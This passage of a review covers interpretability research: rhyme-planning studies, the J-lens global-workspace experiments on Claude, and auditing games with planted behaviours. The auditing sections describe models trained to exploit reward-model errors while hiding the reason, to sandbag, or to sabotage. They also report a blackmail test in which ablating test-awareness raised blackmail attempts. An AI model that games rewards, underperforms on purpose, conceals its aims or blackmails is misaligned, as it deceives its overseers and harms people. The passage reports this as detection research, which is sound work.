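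Two other studies suggest that larger models do more to prepare the rhyme at the line break. In *What's the plan?* (2026), changing activations at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model, but changing them at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme. Probes at the line break outperformed probes at the next position by a margin that grew with model size, though this evidence is only correlational.

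In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no plan at the line break. In most experiments, the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, and activating features for a different word worked best at or next to the prompt's last token. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the result probably reflects where an intervention most directly affects the next word, not where the model chooses a rhyme.

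Jacopin then activated the features at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 lines, the new word appeared as the first word and the rhyme did not change. This could have been because Jacopin had selected features by the words they directly promote, which might miss features for planning. Finally, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, without using the transcoders. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

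Jacopin describes this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies rather than a refutation, and the other studies support that reading. Whether a model chooses a rhyme early seems to depend on its size and possibly its family. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed or disproved the result for Haiku itself.

### Can one model stand for others?

Biecek and colleagues defend detailed studies of single models by pointing to neurology. Broca located an area for producing speech by examining one patient, known as Tan. Brenda Milner studied another, H.M., for over fifty years and showed that the hippocampus is needed to form lasting memories. In 1986 the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that a single patient can be more informative than a group, because patients' injuries differ and averaging hides those differences.

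The same can happen with models. Suppose that changing activations at the line break redirects 80% of rhymes in half of the models tested and none in the rest. The average would be 40%, but no model tested would have that rate.

The analogy gives weaker support for expecting other models to share Haiku's mechanisms. Human brains develop from very similar genes, so a finding about H.M.'s hippocampus was likely to apply to other people. Language models have similar architectures and much of the same training text, but their developers make different choices and training starts from different random weights. Biecek and colleagues accept that single cases only suggest hypotheses, which studies of groups have to test. In the rhyme experiments, studies of groups of models tested the original result and showed that it did not apply to every model.

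An attribution graph may not generalise to other prompts, even in the same model. The joint report compares these graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one occasion. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to find out how it adds numbers in general.

Biecek and colleagues want to make such comparisons easier through a discipline they call Model Science. Researchers would verify that a model works, explore how it works, steer its behaviour and study how further training changes it. They would record findings about particular versions of models in a shared, independently run repository. Interest in a model now drops when a newer one beats it on benchmarks, even if millions of people still use the old one. Biecek and colleagues accept that all this research already exists, but they say it is split among separate communities,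 so someone auditing a faulty model may never hear of the research that could explain the fault.

### Are networks too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the whole approach is probably mistaken. They think AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns, as researchers of complex systems usually do. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

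They also argue that explaining an advanced model to a person would require compressing it more than a billion times, because its weights take up terabytes and a person can grasp only about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such compression were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. And if the short explanation leaves out rare cases, it omits those where accidents are most likely.

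Lindsey and colleagues concede part of this. Their most consistent finding was how complex the model is even in simple cases, and they think a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph.

But the argument from size applies to explanations of a whole model. The account of the Dallas prompt takes a few sentences and correctly predicts what happens when researchers substitute California for Texas. Nobody could use it to build a smaller Haiku, because it covers almost nothing else the model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If so, the size of the weights doesn't determine the length of an explanation, though the explanations may still be too long to be useful.

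Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples from other sciences aren't clear evidence against studying mechanisms, because biologists study mechanisms alongside larger patterns. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect AI research to combine approaches similarly, with observing behaviour as important as tracing circuits. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that examining parts separately fails to show how a system works as a whole. They propose coordinating several strategies from the life sciences to discover how the parts are organised.

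Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a poor track record of methods that looked promising at first and later disappointed, including sparse autoencoders. Their list does not include attribution graphs, which were two months old at the time. Since then, the graphs have led to predictions that held for the original model, though mostly in selected cases.

The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because researchers can graph a strange response after they have seen it, but they can't use the graph to predict which prompt will cause the next one. The method also tends to fail on unusual inputs. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the reason because the graph at the disguised words consisted almost entirely of error terms. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their method would very likely miss computations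 that matter for safety, so a search that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. Researchers then don't have to trace every connection. But they find these patterns using example prompts, so they too have to check whether a pattern still works on prompts unlike the examples.

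## Testing a neuroscience theory inside Claude

Circuit tracing starts from one answer and works backwards, so researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. They can also start with a hypothesis borrowed from another science. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) worked out what a theory of human consciousness would predict about a language model and tested those predictions on Anthropic's Claude.

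Global workspace theory starts from the observation that people are unaware of most of what their brains do. You can describe what you plan to cook tonight, but not how your brain keeps you balanced or recognises the letters in this sentence. In 1988 Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processes, which work in parallel and largely separately, and a small shared store called the workspace. Information in the workspace becomes available to all these processes at once, including those that produce speech, which is why people can report what the workspace contains.

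If a language model has something similar, a small part of what it represents should differ from the rest in five ways. The model should be able to report this part, control it on request, reason with it and use it for many purposes, but should not need it for routine tasks.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

In experiments on people, researchers usually treat a thought as conscious if the person can report it. Gurnee's team therefore looked for activations that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

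Let *h*(*k*, *t*) be the residual stream at layer *k* and token *t*. A small change to this vector also changes the final layer's vectors, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It gives the change in each number of a final vector per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. The team calculated it on 1,000 text extracts and took the average:

*J*ₖ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(*k*, *t*), over all extracts, all *t* and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

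To read an activation *h* at layer *k*, they multiply it by this average and convert the result into words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*ₖ*h*))

Here norm is the rescaling the model usually applies before its output, *W* is the model's own matrix for turning a final vector into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging distinguishes patterns that generally make the model more likely to output a word from patterns that do so only in one prompt. Suppose pattern A raises the logit of "rain" by 3 in one extract out of ten and does nothing in the others, while pattern B raises it by 0.5 in all ten. The averages are 0.3 and 0.5, so the lens links "rain" more strongly to B.

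An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it is good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the intermediate steps. On one prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens mostly showed "red" throughout.

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of combinations that use only a few directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such combination, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

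Most of the experiments swap two directions. If an activation contains 4 units of "spider" and none of "ant", the swap changes it to contain no "spider" and 4 units of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

### Five predictions about Claude

The prediction about reporting is partly true by construction, because the J-lens selects activations that affect what the model says. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list. When the team swapped it with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

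The researchers tested whether activations outside the J-space carry the same information and work equally well. They recorded Claude's full representation of various concepts and split each one into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so 5% of the time. This small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, so the remainders had worked only by changing the J-space.

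Claude can also control the J-space on request, though imperfectly. The team told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-lens list. When the team asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the list showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". But mentioning a concept in the prompt had almost as much effect as telling Claude to concentrate on it.

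In a better test of control, the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. This raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations but hardly moved a Python-code probe that ignored the J-space. Real Python code moved such probes a lot. The instruction changed what was in the J-space without changing how the model represented the code itself.

To test reasoning, the researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the answer changed to match the new middle step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

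Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the swaps had worked only because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", both should have taken effect at the same depth. The team also built representations of the middle steps without the J-lens and split them as before. The J-space parts changed the answer in 61% of trials. The remainders changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the J-space was held fixed.

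The theory also predicts that many processes can use the same information. When the team swapped "France" for "China", Claude answered three different questions with China's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, rising to 101 when the team doubled the strength. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in directions that the J-lens misses.

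Finally, routine tasks should not depend on the workspace. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Claude then called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

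A test with line lengths gave a similar result. Claude must keep track of a line's length to break it at the right width, but no count appeared in the J-space while it did so. Numbers did appear there when the team asked Claude how long a line was. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where it broke the line.

### Blocking the J-space

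The team then tried to suppress the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a band of layers. They kept any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from giving its answer.

Claude still wrote fluently. Even when the ablation covered the widest band of layers, scores stayed close to normal for multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, and judging sentiment or grammar. Scores on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on analogies, trivia, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a shift cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Scores on school maths problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

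Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as the loss of higher-order cognitive functions. That fits the results only roughly. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, yet trivia scores fell sharply, although some trivia questions do require several steps. Dividing the tasks by the kind of answer they require fits about as well. In the tasks where performance held up, the prompt supplies the answer or there are only a few possible answers, while in most of the others the model has to find its own words. The ablation may have directly made finding words harder, because it left only likely next tokens untouched and could remove words the model was going to use later in the sentence.

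General damage could also produce this pattern if the surviving tasks were easier. The swaps are the best evidence against that explanation. Damage alone would cause mistakes, but it would not make the model answer 6 for the spider question, or change the language it names while leaving its Spanish intact.

Other experiments included direct controls. When Claude described its own stream of consciousness, suppressing the J-space made its language flatter and more mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. The same thing happened when Claude described another person's experience. The team also found attention heads that copy J-space information between tokens. When researchers injected a concept into Claude's activations, Claude reported it 54% of the time. Ablating the top 1% of these heads reduced that rate to 9%, while ablating the same number of random heads in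 the same layers did not reduce it.

A control of equal size is still not completely fair, because in the middle of the network the next block of neurons responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. Removing a J-lens direction therefore disturbs the model more than removing an equal amount of something else. A fairer control would use directions outside the J-space that affect later layers just as strongly. The most convincing result would be an ablation with the opposite effect, impairing judgements of grammar or sentiment but leaving two-step reasoning intact.

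### Where the parallel with the brain holds and fails

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The most enthusiastic is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed the brain-based version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and see close parallels in reporting, flexible use and the separation of deliberate from automatic processing. They are also impressed that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it.

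Dehaene and Naccache were less satisfied with the evidence for ignition, the sudden switch that the theory predicts when information enters the workspace. When an image is just strong enough to notice, brain activity about a quarter of a second later tends either to spread widely or to die away. They asked for a similar test on Claude, and Gurnee's team added one.

The researchers replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Activations outside the J-space also developed a switch, though somewhat later and less sharply. So although the result resembles ignition, it is better evidence that the model settles on one interpretation than that information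 has to pass a threshold to enter a workspace.

The size of the workspace was another problem, because about 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, whereas human working memory is usually estimated at three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the 25 were aspects of the same idea, and later experiments supported this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared early on, including animals Claude had not yet read, so it seems to have been representing the category.

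The two systems also work differently. The theory involves special neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Loops between brain areas can sustain a thought, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache think that successive layers, and the model's rereading of its own output, may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its long-term connections.

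Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for reporting and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the original theory requires. Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. Gurnee's team offers no evidence of separate modules, which the third claim requires.

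They also question one argument for a shared workspace, that J-lens directions seem to be broadcast because they have unusually wide effects inside the network. The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on the output, so it should tend to find influential ones, even if each has its effects by a different route.

None of these functional tests can settle whether Claude experiences anything.

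### Repeating the tests on an open model

Neel Nanda wrote the third commentary. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used an advance draft of the paper to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They needed only 25 text extracts to build a working J-lens.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
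| A distinct group of middle layers | Present, but less clear than in Claude |
| Middle steps in multilingual prompts | Reproduced |
| Middle steps in two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better |
| Middle steps in poetry and arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated and suggests that the failures may come from mistakes or from Qwen's weaker abilities. The two-step result matters most, because it leaves open the possibility that swapping the countries also partly swaps the answers, which could happen if the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related. The timing experiment made this unlikely in Claude. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy for the test to distinguish swapping the country from swapping the answer. The team did not report repeating the ablation across many tasks, so the evidence for selective damage still comes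 only from Anthropic.

Nanda also doubts one of the practical results. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. After Gurnee's team ablated these and similar directions, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The team concluded that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. But the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing such words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the model never attempted blackmail before the ablation, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

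### What the theory settled in advance

The researchers drew a productive list of experiments from global workspace theory. Without it, they might not have thought to compare naming a language with continuing a passage written in it. Some of the theory's predictions could easily have failed. For instance, the part of a concept outside the J-space, which accounts for over 90% of the variance, might have controlled Claude's reports just as well as the part inside.

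But a successful prediction supports the theory only if simpler explanations predict something else. Nanda reaches many of the same expectations without a theory of the brain. A model that works through several steps before writing a word has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many later circuits might need a result, storing it in one consistent direction that they can all read is efficient. A result that only one circuit uses doesn't need a shared direction. This account predicts the spider and France results, and some of the independence of routine tasks.

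Ignition and competition for limited space would distinguish the two accounts better, but the evidence for them is mixed. When Claude had to concentrate on two concepts while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared together, and the answer appeared somewhere in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This suggests some competition, mainly when the model has to calculate. Control on request may be better evidence for the theory, since Nanda was surprised by it and has no good explanation for it.

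The distinction between automatic and flexible tasks also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but this would make the prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet tell in advance which tasks will need it. Other researchers could test the prediction by classifying new tasks before running the ablation.

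The theory also influenced the choice of instrument. Because scientists usually identify conscious thoughts by asking people to report them, Gurnee's team searched for information that Claude can put into words. The J-lens can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Human thoughts include images and sensations, and this method would miss anything comparable in a model. The finding that Claude's workspace consists of words may therefore partly reflect the method.

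The J-lens can reveal different things in a model with a different vocabulary. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for some whole phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" often appeared when a text was ambiguous, as in the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers steered the model away from four such tokens, it recognised wordplay less often, and in one case it responded to the pun by describing the health benefits of eggs. The result is preliminary, but these tokens may represent a procedure the model is about to carry out, whereas the J-lens usually shows only the information the model is working with.

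## Can investigators find a behaviour planted in a model?

Nobody has an independent account of how Claude works, so Gurnee's team could check its conclusions only by running more experiments. Tracr and InterpBench supply models whose inner workings are known, but those models are tiny. In an auditing game, one group of researchers, the red team, trains a full-sized language model to have a hidden tendency. Another group, the blue team, tries to work out what is wrong with the model without knowing about this training. The red team can then check the blue team's answer and see which methods led to it.

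### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in imitation of human judges. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues built a game around this problem, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises. They planted the tendency in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three kinds of training:

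1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained Haiku on documents, written by a language model, that describe these errors as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers.
3. They trained it never to admit why it did so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

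The team then tested the model on the five errors left out of the second step, and on new ones introduced only in the test. The model exploited errors it had never practised exploiting. The only link between the 52 habits is that reward models supposedly give them high scores, so this is good evidence that the model had learned to seek high scores, and not just 47 separate habits. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, the test separates two explanations that fit the training equally well.

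### How three of the four teams succeeded

Four blue teams investigated the model, with different levels of access. After letting the teams investigate freely for a time, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 habits and asked what its root cause was and whether it had led to any other bad behaviour. Three teams correctly blamed errors in reward models and listed the 52 errors. On the fastest of these teams, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes.

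The three successful teams could search a sample of the model's training data, and the team that failed could not. If exactly one of the four teams had failed for an unrelated reason, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was this team, so the result alone is weak evidence that the data mattered. How the other teams succeeded is better evidence. They all found the small set of documents about reward models, then either read the list of errors there or asked the model for everything it knew on the subject.

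Auditors found clues by talking to the model. It put chocolate in sushi and gave a vague explanation about depth of flavour. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. It gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and read the training text that activated them most. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence worked just as well without using the model, because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving. The team's success therefore doesn't show that it extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

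Features did better in a different test. When an auditor searches the data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe, the search returns other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some for errors in reward models, and researchers showed by switching these on and off that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate. Searching the data can't provide this kind of causal evidence. However, the researchers did this analysis after the game, when they already knew the answer.

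Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same tendency in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model. Two methods that had sometimes exposed the tendency in Haiku failed almost completely on Llama. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of attempts on Haiku, and having it continue a description of a misbehaving assistant had done so in 11.4%.

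The researchers found a feature that became active when Llama exploited the errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. It also responded to the planted documents. But in the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical writing, so its usual label would not have helped much. The researchers did not run a new game and are unsure whether the feature would have led a blue team to the answer.

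### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the Haiku model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

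That is roughly what a few independent attempts would achieve. Four runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time, but something would still have to recognise which run was right. Access to features and the search of the training data mattered most for winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might perform worse on an unfamiliar model.

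Two other agents did more limited jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation was to the original, the higher the reward for the description. Agents given these descriptions found the cause of the Haiku model's behaviour more often than agents with older tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, which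 the losing human team had also lacked.

The descriptions are not always true. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. So the researchers looked for themes that recurred across neighbouring tokens, and checked their conclusions by other methods.

### Which tools work best on 56 models

Testing tools on a single planted behaviour can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting it (sample conversations or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of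 test prompts before the training against confession, and about 2% after the stronger version of it.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each success rate below is an average over 896 runs, with 16 runs per model.

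| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic tool for provoking bad behaviour | 30.9% |
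| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three tools that did best overall were purely behavioural. The value of the five that used the model's internals depended on how the red team had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

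Internal tools still made a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. The agent identified this once in 16 runs by chatting with the model, and eight times with a sparse autoencoder that showed features related to AI governance. But the feature list wasn't necessary, since two of the behavioural tools with a helper led to 15 successes each.

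These figures measure how well one agent used each tool, and the agent often used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Features pointed to the input formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's results because it produced false confessions, which the agent then pursued. The tools might therefore rank differently with a better auditor.

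The winning tool's lead may also be partly due to how the researchers planted the behaviours. Its success rate was over 80% on models trained on documents, which had learned the behaviour from plain text and could reproduce it in the same form. Its advantage was modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession.

*Pando* (2026) varied whether a model's account of its own decisions was faithful, false or missing. When the account was faithful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method. When it was false or missing, methods that use gradients to measure how much each part of the input affects the answer helped. Comparisons on models that give faithful accounts therefore can't show how much internal methods would help with a deceptive one.

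### Adding harmless models

An auditor in AuditBench knows that every model has something wrong with it. In a real audit, a method that flags every model as faulty would be useless, however many planted behaviours it had found in tests. Harmless models in an auditing game serve as null controls, like the untrained networks in the dead-salmon study.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran such a game with partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blue team five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on certain tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that the red team had added as distractions. The blue team classified only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging. When the rules let it train the models further, it got two right. Both scores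 are below the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would give on average.

Further training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

The auditor did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Three versions of Claude sabotaged work for Anthropic but had not been trained to hide it, and two versions were harmless. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

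The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but their scores barely changed the averages. Suppose that 10 conversations out of 2,100 score 9 for bad behaviour and all the others score 2. The average is 2.03, compared with 2 for a model with no such conversations. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weak evidence about a model that hides its sabotage.

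### What planted behaviours can stand in for

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists use to study disease. These animals can match a human disease in its cause, its symptoms or its response to treatment without matching all three. For example, a strain of mouse used to study Duchenne muscular dystrophy lacks the same muscle protein as human patients, but its illness is much milder.

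Monkeys can develop the symptoms of Parkinson's disease after exposure to MPTP, a toxin that kills dopamine-producing brain cells. Hardly any patients have encountered this toxin, but experiments on these monkeys helped surgeons identify a part of the brain where electrical stimulation relieves patients' symptoms. The treatment works in patients too because it deals with the effects of losing the cells. A drug that protects monkeys from the toxin might do nothing for patients, whose cells die for other reasons.

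An auditing tool that works by provoking a behaviour may not depend much on how the model acquired it, but a tool that detects traces of the training that planted it could fail on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence from Minder and colleagues that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which could make planted behaviours unusually easy to find.

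Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for examining a model's internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code, giving the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

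The agent predicted no better with sparse autoencoders, text descriptions of activations or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than it did from reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong, whereas in natural cases the cause is usually in the prompt already. The text descriptions nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

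The test excluded ablation, patching and steering because intervening on the model would be close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The test therefore counts only against reading activations, not against internal methods in general. Text descriptions have also helped with at least one natural fault. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions showed Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that it was treating the user as someone whose real language was Russian. This led them to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen's team replies that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

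Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor's team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might leave written reasoning that an auditor could notice.

The training recipe can change the results of interpretability methods even when the planted behaviour is the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small model with up to seven recipes each, and found that the results depended strongly on the recipe. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) think that unintended damage from the training may be part of the reason. They propose checking that the altered model keeps its general abilities, and that its writing and activations still resemble those of the original model.

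One way to reduce the damage is to blend the weights from before and after the training:

*W*(blend) = (1 − *q*) × *W*(before) + *q* × *W*(after)

In one model with a planted medical bias about age, setting *q* to 0.8 restored some of the lost ability without weakening the bias. Below about 0.6, the bias became too weak for the study.

Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with planted medical biases and found that more realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. A tool that examines a model's internals detected more of a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These correlations don't show that losing abilities caused the difference, but they make it risky to judge a tool on one set of models.

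The designers of these games mostly agree about their limits. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams, and points out that a real model may not come with a few documents that explain its fault. It defends the game as practice and as a way to discover techniques. To address the problem of unrepresentative models, the AuditBench team tests tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

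### A correct answer without a mechanism

The winning answer in the Haiku game was that the model exploits errors in reward models. This is a purpose explanation, and a team could give it after reading the right documents, without knowing how the network decides to add chocolate. AuditBench likewise counts a run as successful if the agent describes the behaviour correctly. Such an answer may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but repairing the model without side effects may require knowing more.

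The red team couldn't grade an answer about the mechanism anyway, since it doesn't know the mechanism either. Boglioni and colleagues' method of confining facts to chosen weights suggests a way to test this too. The red team would confine the planted behaviour to a known part of the network and ask the blue team to find both the behaviour and its location. The red team would then know where the behaviour was, though still not every step that produced it, and the model would be even less like an ordinarily trained one.
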